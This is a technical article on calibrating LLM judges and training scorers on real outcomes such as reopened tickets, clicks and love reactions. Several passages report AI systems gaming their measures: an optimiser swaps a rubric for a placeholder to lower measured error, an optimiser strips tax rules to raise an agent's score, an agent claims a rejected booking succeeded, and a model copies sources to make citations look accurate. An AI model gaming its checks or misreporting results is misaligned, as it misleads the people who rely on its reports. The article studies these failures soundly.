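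The method improves precision only if the judge explains much of the variation in outcomes. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is ρ and the unlabelled sample is very large, *n* labels give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. With ρ² = 0.4, 200 labels are equivalent to about 330. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests 0.4 as the level at which a judge becomes worth using, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

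Even if the map were accurate for B, its predictions from the support judge's scores would explain only about 3% of the variation in whether B's tickets stay closed, so they would shrink the margin of error by only 1.5%. To estimate how often B's tickets stay closed, the firm might as well average the 200 outcomes and ignore the judge. The map is still useful before the firm has any outcomes for B.

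A poor judge can make the basic estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight that it estimates from the data. If the judge is uninformative, the weight is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the simple average of the labels.

Arawjo's simulations show why teams shouldn't run significance tests on raw grades. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when the judge and human raters agree almost perfectly. This is probably because such a judge adds little noise, so a small bias in favour of one group of outputs is enough to produce a significant result.

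### Choosing a method by the number of labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts prediction-powered inference with an older approach that treats the judge as a faulty test. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the true share of good replies is

(share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it rejects. The denominator equals the net detection rate that Luo and Gao used at Meta. When that rate is 0.41, a one-point error in the share passed becomes a 2.4-point error in the result.

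Landesberg and Narayan compared this correction with their own calibration method on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. Both gave intervals with about the right coverage, but the calibration intervals were a ninth as wide. The older correction did better when the share of good cases in the labelled sample differed from the share in the test data. When 30% or 70% of the labelled sample was good, compared with about 51% of the test data, calibration was off by 0.14, while the older correction stayed close to the true value. A firm that has deliberately labelled mostly failures should therefore use the older correction or reweight its sample.

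Straight-line maps need the fewest labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits one with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a mild prior expectation that the judge is already accurate. If a judge uses several rubrics, the method can estimate their maps together, so that data from the other rubrics informs the estimate for a rubric with only five labels. Morandi argues that if a map's slope is probably below about 0.3, the judge barely tracks quality on that rubric, and the team should fix the judge's instructions instead of correcting its scores.

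Morandi compared this straight-line map with a *flow*, a small neural network that can learn a curved map. The raw scores were too high by 0.71 points on a five-point scale. With 100 labels, both methods removed nearly all of that error, and the straight line reproduced the spread of the reference scores better. With 1,500 labels, the flow did better on every measure of spread and single-item accuracy, with an average error of 0.320 points against 0.359. The straight line improved little after 30 to 50 labels. However, the reference scores came from GPT-4, and Morandi created the judge's scores artificially, with a curve that no straight line could fit. With another judge, the flow might overtake the straight line at a different number of labels.

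*Quantile matching* aligns whole distributions. If the judge's median grade is 4.5 and the human raters' median is 3.8, a 4.5 becomes a 3.8, and likewise for every other percentile. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested it with four judges on five sets of human ratings, and it ranked best overall among 17 methods. It suits dashboards that show how scores are distributed, but not yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a ticket is reopened. If 75% of tickets stay closed, it would convert the top 75% of scores to 1 and the rest to 0. It also ignores which score goes with which outcome, so it could make a judge that grades at random look right.

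| Labels available | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Collect more first | Arawjo's software reports no statistics below this number |
| 15 to about 100 | Straight line, shared across rubrics if possible | Can't fit a curve or change the ranking of generators |
| A few hundred | Isotonic map, with an audit for each new generator | Flat beyond the highest and lowest scores in the data |
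| 1,000 or more | Flexible model that can also use length or ticket type | May learn patterns that hold only for past generators |

These ranges are rough and come mostly from studies of ratings. Ticket outcomes are noisier. The support firm needs about 850 tickets with the same score to estimate the closing rate at that score to within three percentage points.

As the recovery tests showed, a map that preserves the order of the scores can't help the firm choose between drafts. Subasic and colleagues found a median rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494 both before and after calibration. A map that also uses length can reorder drafts, because it adds information that isn't in the grade.

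### Replacing the judge model

A new judge model may use the scale differently even if the rubric stays the same. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, keep a fixed set of 32 conversations with human ratings and run each new judge on it. They then convert a score *s* with

*t*(*s*) = μ_h + (σ_h/σ_m)(*s* − μ_m),

where μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and μ_m and σ_m are those of the new judge's scores. If the humans average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the new judge averages 4.2 with one of 0.4, a raw 4.4 becomes 3.9.

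The choice of conversations mattered more than their number. Eight carefully chosen conversations worked about as well as 32 carefully chosen ones, and slightly better than 32 chosen at random. The conversion also carried over from conversations between strangers to calls with AI booking agents, where it reduced the average distance between different judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29.

The judges themselves did not improve. On the booking calls, a rule that always chose the shorter call picked the more successful one 65% of the time, and most judges did no better. Human raters agreed with the majority of their colleagues 84% of the time.

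The support firm can use its log to fit a new map without waiting another 14 days, by having the new judge grade stored replies whose outcomes it already knows. Since the old judge decided which replies customers received, the firm should include the low-scored drafts it released at random, with their weights. It should leave its anchor set out of the fitting.

### Predicting the effect of something new

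The hardest use of a calibration map is to predict how users will respond to a kind of change nobody has tested. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, examines this with the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of thousands of A/B tests of news headlines. Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict a typical user's click rate for each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect found in the real tests.

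On held-out experiments, the estimate from a linear calibration map was 3.8 standard errors from the real effect. Two more flexible models, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, gave estimates within sampling error of the real effect.

Random variation in the model's answers also makes effects look too small. Persson and colleagues show that if this noise has the same variance as the real differences between predictions, a straight-line map halves the estimated effect. Averaging five answers per headline, both when fitting the map and when using it, would recover 83% of the effect.

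The flexible maps rely on the same two conditions as a surrogate index. The prediction must meet Prentice's requirement, and its relationship to users' behaviour must be the same for the new treatment as for the old ones. Spotify points out that a company can partly check both conditions on past experiments but can't verify either for a new treatment without showing it to users. The conditions also become less plausible the more the new treatment differs from the old ones, which is when skipping the experiment would save the most. Headlines are close to an ideal case because they are short and have a simple outcome and a long record of similar tests. Few companies have thousands of past experiments of a single kind, and a map may stop working within months, even if the model's name stays the same.

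Schultzberg got a more discouraging result with 183 headline changes from the same archive. His judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but after correction for noise, changes in them explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. He calculated that a headline's rating would have to rise by 134 points before a publisher could skip the A/B test with at most a 10% risk that the new headline was no better. The scale has only 100 points, so every headline would still need a test.

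The question put to the judge probably explains part of the difference, since a clear headline can give readers less reason to click. The two analyses also tested different things. Spotify's maps recovered the average effect across many experiments, whereas Schultzberg asked whether the score could predict the effect of each individual change, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to launch it.

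## Revising the criteria and their weights

A calibration map can't separate drafts with the same score, such as the charming but wrong reply and the dry but correct one that both averaged 3.75 in the opening example. To choose better drafts, the firm has to change the criteria or their weights.

### Fitting the weights to outcomes

The support judge's score weights accuracy, completeness, warmth and brevity at 25% each. To check these weights, the firm can regress the outcome on the four grades. The regression estimates how much the chance of a ticket staying closed changes with one more point on each criterion, when the other grades stay the same.

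The estimates are noisy. If 75% of tickets stay closed and the grades on a criterion have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of its coefficient is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 tickets. If the accuracy and completeness grades have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients more than double, because few tickets score high on one and low on the other.

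To avoid chasing this noise, the firm can pull the estimates towards the old weights, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. It chooses the coefficients *w*ₖ that minimise

Σᵢ (*Yᵢ* − *b* − Σₖ *w*ₖ*s*ᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ (*w*ₖ − *w*ₖ⁰)²,

where *s*ᵢₖ is the grade of reply *i* on criterion *k*, *b* is a constant and *w*ₖ⁰ is the old coefficient. The first sum measures how badly the weights fit the outcomes. The second adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights, and λ sets its size. If the criteria are uncorrelated, each new coefficient is a compromise:

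*w*ₖ = *c* × (estimate from the data) + (1 − *c*) × *w*ₖ⁰, with *c* = *nv*/(*nv* + λ).

Here *n* is the number of tickets and *v* is the variance of the grades on that criterion. With *v* = 1 and λ = 1,000, 1,000 tickets move each coefficient halfway to the new estimate, and 9,000 tickets move it nine-tenths of the way.

Suppose the closing rate used to rise by 8 percentage points for each point on the average score. Each criterion had a quarter of the weight, so its old coefficient is 2 percentage points. The table shows invented estimates from 1,000 tickets.

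| Criterion | Old coefficient | Estimate from the data | After shrinkage | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Completeness | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Warmth | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 22% |
| Brevity | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 9% |

With these weights, the score of the charming but wrong reply falls from 3.75 to 3.25, and that of the dry but correct one rises to 4.28. The outcome data could instead have favoured the charming reply, as in the opening section, and shrinkage would only have slowed the change in weights.

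The firm should test the new weights on later tickets. It could fit them on tickets from January to March, choose λ by how well each value predicts April's outcomes, and compare the old and new weights once on May's tickets. A random sample held back from the first three months would reflect the same outages and generator version as the tickets used for fitting, so it wouldn't show whether the weights work on later tickets. If the firm tries ten sets of weights on May's tickets and keeps the best, it needs June's tickets for an unbiased test.

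Confounding is a problem here too. If the generator writes more warmly to customers with forgotten passwords, whose tickets are easy to close, warmth will appear to close tickets. The two-draft experiment avoids this because a coin toss decides which draft to send. The firm regresses the outcome on half the difference between the sent draft's grades and the unsent draft's. Even then, the apparent effect of warmth might come from some other feature of warm drafts that the judge doesn't grade.

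### Criteria and weights from about 80 ratings

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2026) automates the choice of criteria as well as their weights. A language model uses the task description and a sample of human feedback to write 17 candidate scorers, most of them LLM judges that each score one criterion. AutoMetrics adds ready-made metrics from a collection of 48 and narrows the pool to the 30 that seem most relevant. It then fits a regression to the feedback, keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, and refits the regression using only those five.

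The method, partial least squares, looks for weights *w* of fixed total length that maximise

cov(*Xw*, *y*)²,

where *X* holds the standardised scores and *y* the human feedback. In this version, each weight is proportional to that candidate's own correlation with the feedback. Overlapping candidates therefore don't make the weights unstable, which helps when there are 30 candidates and only 80 ratings. The disadvantage is that two candidates that measure the same thing can both get large weights.

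Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on simplified sentences, chatbot replies, product descriptions, code suggestions and travel plans. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of outputs two rankings put in the same order. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had the highest correlation on all five tasks. Ryan and colleagues report that its largest gain over an ordinary LLM judge was 33.4%, for product descriptions, but the correlations they give for that task (0.382 against 0.272) imply a gain of about 40%. The margins of error are 0.05 and 0.13, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics did worse than the ordinary judge on travel plans (−0.034 against 0.199), where it had only 37 examples to learn from.

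Only the code suggestions came with a record of behaviour, namely whether programmers accepted them. On these, AutoMetrics reached a correlation of 0.145, much better than the ordinary judge's 0.025, but one ready-made metric reached 0.138 by itself. Acceptance is also an early signal, like a thumbs-up, since the programmer may not yet know whether the code works.

The figure of 80 ratings comes from a test on three of the datasets. Ryan and colleagues trained AutoMetrics on samples of 5 to 640 examples, and its performance levelled off at about 80. The support firm would probably need far more than 80 tickets, because outcomes are noisier than ratings.

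They also used AutoMetrics as a training target for an airline-service agent in τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The agent ran 25 training tasks eight times each, and AutoMetrics used the true results to produce five criteria. It dropped two because their weights were negative. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on the remaining three. The agent's success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the true results directly. The margins of error, 6 and 11 points, are too wide to show which target was better.

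Ryan and colleagues found that criteria produced with one judge model work less well with another, so a firm that changes judge models should run the process again. They also want domain experts to remove criteria that match the feedback only by coincidence, because the automatic filter misses some of them.

### Criteria to keep whatever they predict

An automatic filter can also remove a criterion that the firm needs. Suppose the support firm adds a safety check, which fails any draft that reveals another customer's data or gives dangerous advice. In a month, 40 of 10,000 drafts fail, and the firm blocks them all. Every reply in the outcome log has therefore passed the check, so its grade never varies and can't predict outcomes. This is the most extreme case of a restricted range of scores.

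The shrinkage formula correctly keeps the old coefficient, because the variance *v* is zero and so *c* is zero. Many standard methods shrink towards zero instead, and would give the check no weight. AutoMetrics would also leave the check out of its top five. If the firm then deleted the check, it would start sending about 40 unsafe replies a month.

Honesty can get the wrong weight even when it varies across replies. Suppose 200 replies falsely promise a refund within three weeks, and 85% of those tickets are still closed on day 14, compared with 75% of the rest. The regression then gives honesty a negative coefficient. The estimate may be accurate about closed tickets, but no coefficient could justify allowing false promises.

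The firm should therefore keep such criteria out of the regression and treat them as duties. It should block any draft that fails a duty, however high its other grades, and use the weighted score only to rank the drafts that pass. The firm can use outcomes to adjust the weights, but only the people responsible for its intent can change the list of duties.

Duties need a different test. The firm can take 100 sound replies, insert a false promise into each, and count how many the judge blocks. Ryan and colleagues ran a milder version, in which a language model deliberately made outputs worse. AutoMetrics gave the damaged version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A lower score isn't enough for a duty, because the judge has to fail the draft. The firm also needs auditors to check ordinary replies, since false promises that occur naturally may be subtler than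 planted ones.

A small weight can be misleading even for a criterion that isn't a duty. If accuracy and completeness nearly always rise together, the regression may assign most of the weight to one of them this month and to the other next month. Before dropping either, the firm should check whether predictions on later tickets get worse without it.

### Finding a missing criterion

Reweighting can't help if the rubric leaves out something that matters to customers. To find what is missing, the firm can pair tickets of the same type whose replies got nearly the same grades, but where only one of the two customers came back. A reader then looks for a difference between the replies that the rubric doesn't cover.

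For example, two customers ask how to download their invoices, and both replies score 4.25. One says to click "Export". The other says the button is under "Billing" and only administrators can see it. The reader proposes adding a criterion that replies should say where to find anything they mention.

Many of these differences in outcome are due to chance. If every reply had a 75% chance of keeping its ticket closed, two equally good replies would still have different outcomes 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The firm should therefore hide the outcomes again and ask the reader to guess which reply failed. If the guesses are right only half the time, the firm probably can't learn much from the pairs.

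The firm then tests each proposed criterion on fresh tickets. Suppose it takes 800 replies with scores near 4, half of which say where to find things. If 84% of those tickets stay closed, against 75% of the others, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors. That would be convincing for a single proposal. If the reader made 20 proposals, one would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the firm should require about three standard errors, which this criterion still meets. Finally, the firm checks whether replies to easy tickets meet the criterion more often, since that could explain the difference.

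### Rubrics induced from task results

A language model can revise the rubric in place of a human reader. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, August 2026) describes RubricForge, a system that uses real task results to rewrite a judge's rubric. Its purpose is to reduce *over-crediting*, where a judge passes an agent that sounds successful but has failed.

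The judge model, which stays the same throughout, starts with a generic rubric and grades a small batch of finished tasks. A language model then reads the cases where the verdict was wrong, along with their true results, and writes a new rubric. The rubric has to describe evidence that the judge could see in the record, such as an error message from the booking system. The program tests each new rubric on separate validation tasks and keeps the one that agrees best with the true results.

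The main experiment used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where a program checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Quinn and colleagues used 85 attempts to write the rubric, 26 to choose between versions and 62 for the final test. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge.

| On the 62 test attempts | Generic rubric | Induced rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 |
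| Successes recognised (of 10) | 2 | 2 |
| Verdicts that were right | 72.6% | 77.4% |

The induced rubric reduced over-crediting from 9 attempts to 6, a drop of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The improvement in agreement isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.248). In one of the three attempts that account for the difference, the booking system had rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge accepted the agent's claim, while the judge using the induced rubric found the error.

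The judge did poorly with both rubrics, missing eight of the ten successes each time. Marking every attempt a failure would have been right 83.9% of the time. On WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit, the induced rubric ranked attempts slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.410 against 0.370), but its scores were further from the true scores. Both benchmarks provide a definite result for each task, which a support firm rarely has.

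Quinn and colleagues also removed each of the five induced criteria in turn and repeated the test. Removing the requirement to confirm that the customer's request was carried out raised the number of wrongly passed failures from six to seven. Removing the requirement to authenticate the customer changed nothing. That criterion had no predictive value in this test, but airline agents still have a duty to check who is asking before they alter a booking.

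### Six rounds of editing, and an inverted label

Better wording in the prompt does not always improve a judge's ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running automatic optimisers on ten sets of test cases. Nine concern legal and commercial documents. In the tenth, a judge rates the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi used this set for six rounds of edits to the judge's prompt.

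| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches with the reference score | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for code that leaks memory on a server | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
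| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

The edits in rounds 2 to 5 addressed real faults. For example, the judge had given a service that would run out of memory under load a 4 for robustness, where an engineer had given it a 1. But none of these edits increased the number of exact matches. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore or dilute a rubric's text but can't avoid a fixed order of output. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a gain of three matches over the original prompt, from a single run of each version. A language model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, after being tuned against engineers' scores for the other 15.

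Errors in the reference labels did more damage. In one of the legal sets, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels by looking for particular text. If the text was missing, it labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. An agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

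In that case the optimiser was changing the agent, but a rubric fitted to the same label would have gone wrong in the same way. The support firm has this kind of error when a ticket counts as reopened because the customer wrote "thanks, that worked". An optimiser given those labels might add a criterion that penalises replies that invite an answer. The firm should find and correct such labels before any program learns from them.

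In an early prototype, an optimiser improved a judge's measured accuracy by replacing its whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the surrounding software filled in each missing rating with a 3. Because the human ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric. A person later noticed the mistake.

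Wahi suggests asking whether a new rule would still be right if someone replaced every test case. A limit on contract length taken from a published standard passes this test. If an optimiser inferred the same limit from three failed cases that happened to exceed it, the limit passes for the wrong reason. Nobody can tell the two limits apart from their wording, so the firm should record where each rule came from.

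### Criteria drift

People also change their criteria as they grade, which Shankar and co-authors named *criteria drift* in 2024. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often work out what their criteria are by grading. The researchers built their tool, EvalGen, around this process. It proposed criteria based on a person's feedback on a few outputs, then refined them with that person.

Unlike the drift discussed so far, criteria drift can narrow the gap between the scorer and the intent. Suppose the support manager begins with the judge's four criteria. After 60 replies, she finds one that asks the customer to email a card number, and she adds a rule against it. She always wanted replies to be safe, but hadn't thought of this case. If the rubric had been fixed after the first day, it would still lack this rule.

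Other changes are harder to defend. If most of the 60 replies are long, the manager may come to see long replies as normal and unintentionally grade them less strictly. To check, she can regrade the first 20 replies without looking at her earlier grades. If her grades have changed and she can't give a reason that would make sense to a colleague who hadn't seen the replies, she should go back to the old standard. If she can, she should regrade the earlier replies under the new standard so that the firm doesn't fit its judge to two different ones.

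Outcomes are a partial check, since whether a customer reopens a ticket doesn't depend on how strict the manager feels that day. But outcomes can't determine how duties should change, for the same reason they can't determine the duties' weights.

### Rubrics that evolve during training

Some researchers let the rubric change continuously while a generator trains on it, mainly to keep answers from getting tied scores rather than to match downstream outcomes. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and trains the generator on the differences between their scores. If every answer gets the same score, the generator learns nothing from that question. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these ties in an existing system that alternates between training the generator and training the rubric writer. All the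 answers tied on 32% of questions after 200 training steps and on 44% after 1,000.

A rubric that restores the differences between answers' scores keeps training going, but it may not measure quality any better. For example, a rule that answers should have an even number of sentences would separate them very well without measuring their quality. The signal used to revise the rubric therefore matters.

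| System | What drives changes to the rubric | Outside outcome in the update? |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Differences between the model's own answers, and documents it has retrieved | No |
| EvoRubrics | Spread of scores, variety of criteria, likeness to pre-written rubrics, and improvement in revised answers | No, but the pre-written rubrics are an outside anchor |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | Spread, variety, and improvement as measured by the new rubric itself | No |
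| RACE | Bunched scores start the update, and the old rubric's ranking guides it | No |
| RubricForge | Verdicts that disagree with true task results | Yes, from benchmarks |
| RuHarness | How well each criterion separates successful runs from failed ones, among other measures | Yes, from benchmarks |

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches the web and writes long, referenced answers. Each question starts with a permanent set of criteria based on search results. During training, GPT-4.1 compares the model's latest answers and adds criteria for their strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The program removes added criteria on which every answer scores the same, and keeps those whose scores vary most. The retrieved documents supply facts that the model might have got wrong, but nobody observes whether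 an answer helped a reader.

The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this stage of training, but that gain covers the whole stage and doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria. The removal rule would be dangerous if applied to criteria that cover a support firm's duties, because an added safety criterion would disappear once every sampled answer was safe. The generator could then become unsafe again without losing points until the criterion was added again.

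*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the generator. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts, listed in the table. The self-supervised version has no pre-written rubrics, so the rubric writer has no outside standard. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions from HealthBench and tested it on hard cases from the same benchmark, on other medical questions (RaR-Medicine) and on general instructions (FollowBench).

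| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Fixed, pre-written rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Evolving rubrics with the anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Evolving rubrics without it | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the anchor, the model improved almost as much on the benchmark it had trained on, but it became worse than the untrained model on the other two. A team that checked only the training benchmark would have missed this. The fixed rubrics caused similar losses, so the missing anchor can't be the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

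RACE, the system that Chen, Jiang and colleagues propose, revises its rubrics when scores bunch together. For each affected question, it stores the answers that the old rubric ranked highest and lowest. A new rubric earns the full reward if it keeps the two in the same order and the gap between them is at least as wide as before and above a small minimum. It earns a negative reward if it reverses them. So if the old rubric ranked a charming but wrong answer slightly above a correct one, a new rubric that corrected the mistake would be penalized. If the two answers were tied, a fixed rule decides which counts as better, and the new rubric is rewarded for keeping that arbitrary order.

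Despite this, the generator trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, compared with 71.3 for the system with the fixed schedule. The benchmark results were not used to revise the rubrics. An inherited ranking may do less harm when the old rubric is usually right.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) give task results a larger role in *When the Critic Falls Behind*. Their system, RuHarness, improves the software around an agent, such as its instructions, tools and memory. A language model writes criteria based on reports of failed runs, and a judge that doesn't know the results marks whether each run met them. RuHarness then uses the results to rank the criteria, partly by how well they separate failures from successes. It accepts a change to the software only if the agent's success rate on separate tasks rises by more than five percentage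 points. On tasks the system had never used, the revised agent's success rate averaged 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method and 44.2% for the original agent.

RuHarness sets a criterion aside when the failures it describes stop appearing, and can bring it back if they return. This is safer than deleting it, and it suits criteria meant to find the agent's current weaknesses. A criterion that enforces a duty has to stay active even when no failures appear, because the support firm can't wait for another leak of customer data before it starts checking again.

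## Training a scorer directly on outcomes

A revised rubric can only include criteria that a person or a language model has put into words. A reward model trained on past outputs and their outcomes can learn which features of the text are associated with success without anyone having to describe them. This takes much more data. AutoMetrics' performance levelled off at about 80 ratings, whereas Meta trained a reward model for advertising on about seven million pairs of texts.

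### Single labels and pairs

The simplest training data are *pointwise* labels. Each example has one input, one output and its outcome, such as a customer's message, the reply, and a 1 if the ticket stayed closed. The model learns to predict the probability of a 1. Support tickets naturally come in this form, but a model can predict their labels fairly well just by recognising easy tickets.

*Pairwise* data avoid this problem. Each example has two outputs for the same input, and the label records which did better. Whatever the two outputs share, such as the difficulty of the ticket, can't explain the difference. The usual training method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a score *r* and the probability that output 1 beats output 2 is

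P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the output that won. If the model scores one advertisement 1.2 and another 0.4, it predicts that the first will win with probability 0.69. If the first does win, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the second wins, the loss is 1.17 and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient more than twice as large.

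Adding 10 to both scores would not change any of these numbers. Bradley–Terry scores therefore have no natural zero, and a firm needs a calibration map to turn them into expected outcomes.

Chance can also reverse the labels. Suppose people click on one advertisement 3.3% of the time and on another 3.1% of the time. The better one will have the higher observed rate about 64% of the time after 2,000 showings of each, and 87% of the time after 20,000.

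Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of this noise on product titles at a large online shop. They trained separate models on products with at most 100 page views, 101 to 500, and more than 500. On new pairs of titles with many views, the models favoured the better title 52.3%, 54.9% and 57.6% of the time, respectively.

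Two parallel groups of users saw the same titles, to reduce the noise. Each training pair consisted of a machine-written title that had won in the first group and the human-written one. Some winners had just been lucky, so a pair got full weight if the second group gave the same result and half weight if it didn't. Pairs with a larger gain in clicks also counted for more. In live tests with unweighted pairs, the machine-written title beat the human one for 56.0% of products. Weighting by reliability raised this to 58.5%, and adding the weight for larger gains raised it to 60.2%.

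When pairs aren't available, single labels may be good enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking two replies to the same message than one trained on the pairs. But this test was easier than learning from a real log. Every message had one preferred and one rejected reply, so choosing one at random made the label independent of the message. In the support firm's log, by contrast, easy tickets have better outcomes regardless of the reply.

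### The Facebook advertising study

Facebook advertisers often write several texts for one advertisement and use a Facebook tool to find out which works best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used the tool's records to compare pairs of texts that had run with the same picture, title and targeting. It included only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had appeared at least 2,000 times, and counted the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) as the winner of each pair. However, the tool shows a text more often if it seems to be doing well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

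Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model on single texts and their click rates. It was worse at ordering similar texts, and they considered correct ordering more important than predicting the exact rate.

The pairwise model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, according to the paper's supplement, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent errors must be errors in the labels. If chance had reversed 36% of the labels, as in the example with 2,000 showings, a model that agreed with 57% of them would be right about the true order 75% of the time. Jiang and colleagues don't report how noisy their labels were, so the model's real accuracy is unknown.

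They then trained a generator called AdLlama to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *a*) − β KL − α length(*a*).

Here *r* is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the generator's choice of words has moved from that of the model it started from, and the last term penalises long texts, because the generator tended to write too much. β and α set the size of the two penalties. Longer training kept raising the score, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to decide when to stop training.

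The live trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a generator trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate.

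Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, though no more advertisements. Since Facebook favours the variation that performs best, having more to choose from could have raised click rates even if the average text was no better. The trial also doesn't show that outcomes are better training data than ratings, because the other generator was trained without a reward model. A generator trained on human ratings might have done as well as AdLlama.

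Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for the purchase rate, the real goal. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate much noisier. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they don't report sales figures. Ad text that attracts clicks from curious people who buy nothing would count as a success in both the training data and the trial.

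### Love reactions to a chatbot

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a much rarer signal, the heart or "love reaction" that users of Meta's chatbot give to about 0.1% of messages. They chose it partly because it was related to whether new users came back. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. These are associations, and people who enjoy chatting may both leave more hearts and return more often.

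A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. This gives the model more successes to learn from, but it inflates the predictions without changing their order. The odds of a heart are 111 times higher in the training set than in real use, so a predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%.

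In 85% of random pairs from later conversations, the model scored the message with a heart higher than the one without. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation, since hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores.

The love score was very good at comparing versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues had ten past versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in love reactions Meta had measured when testing that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is high. None of the ten had been trained on the love score.

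The researchers then trained new versions on a combination of helpfulness, safety and love scores, with three different weights on love. They tested each version on about a million prompts from real users.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
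| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
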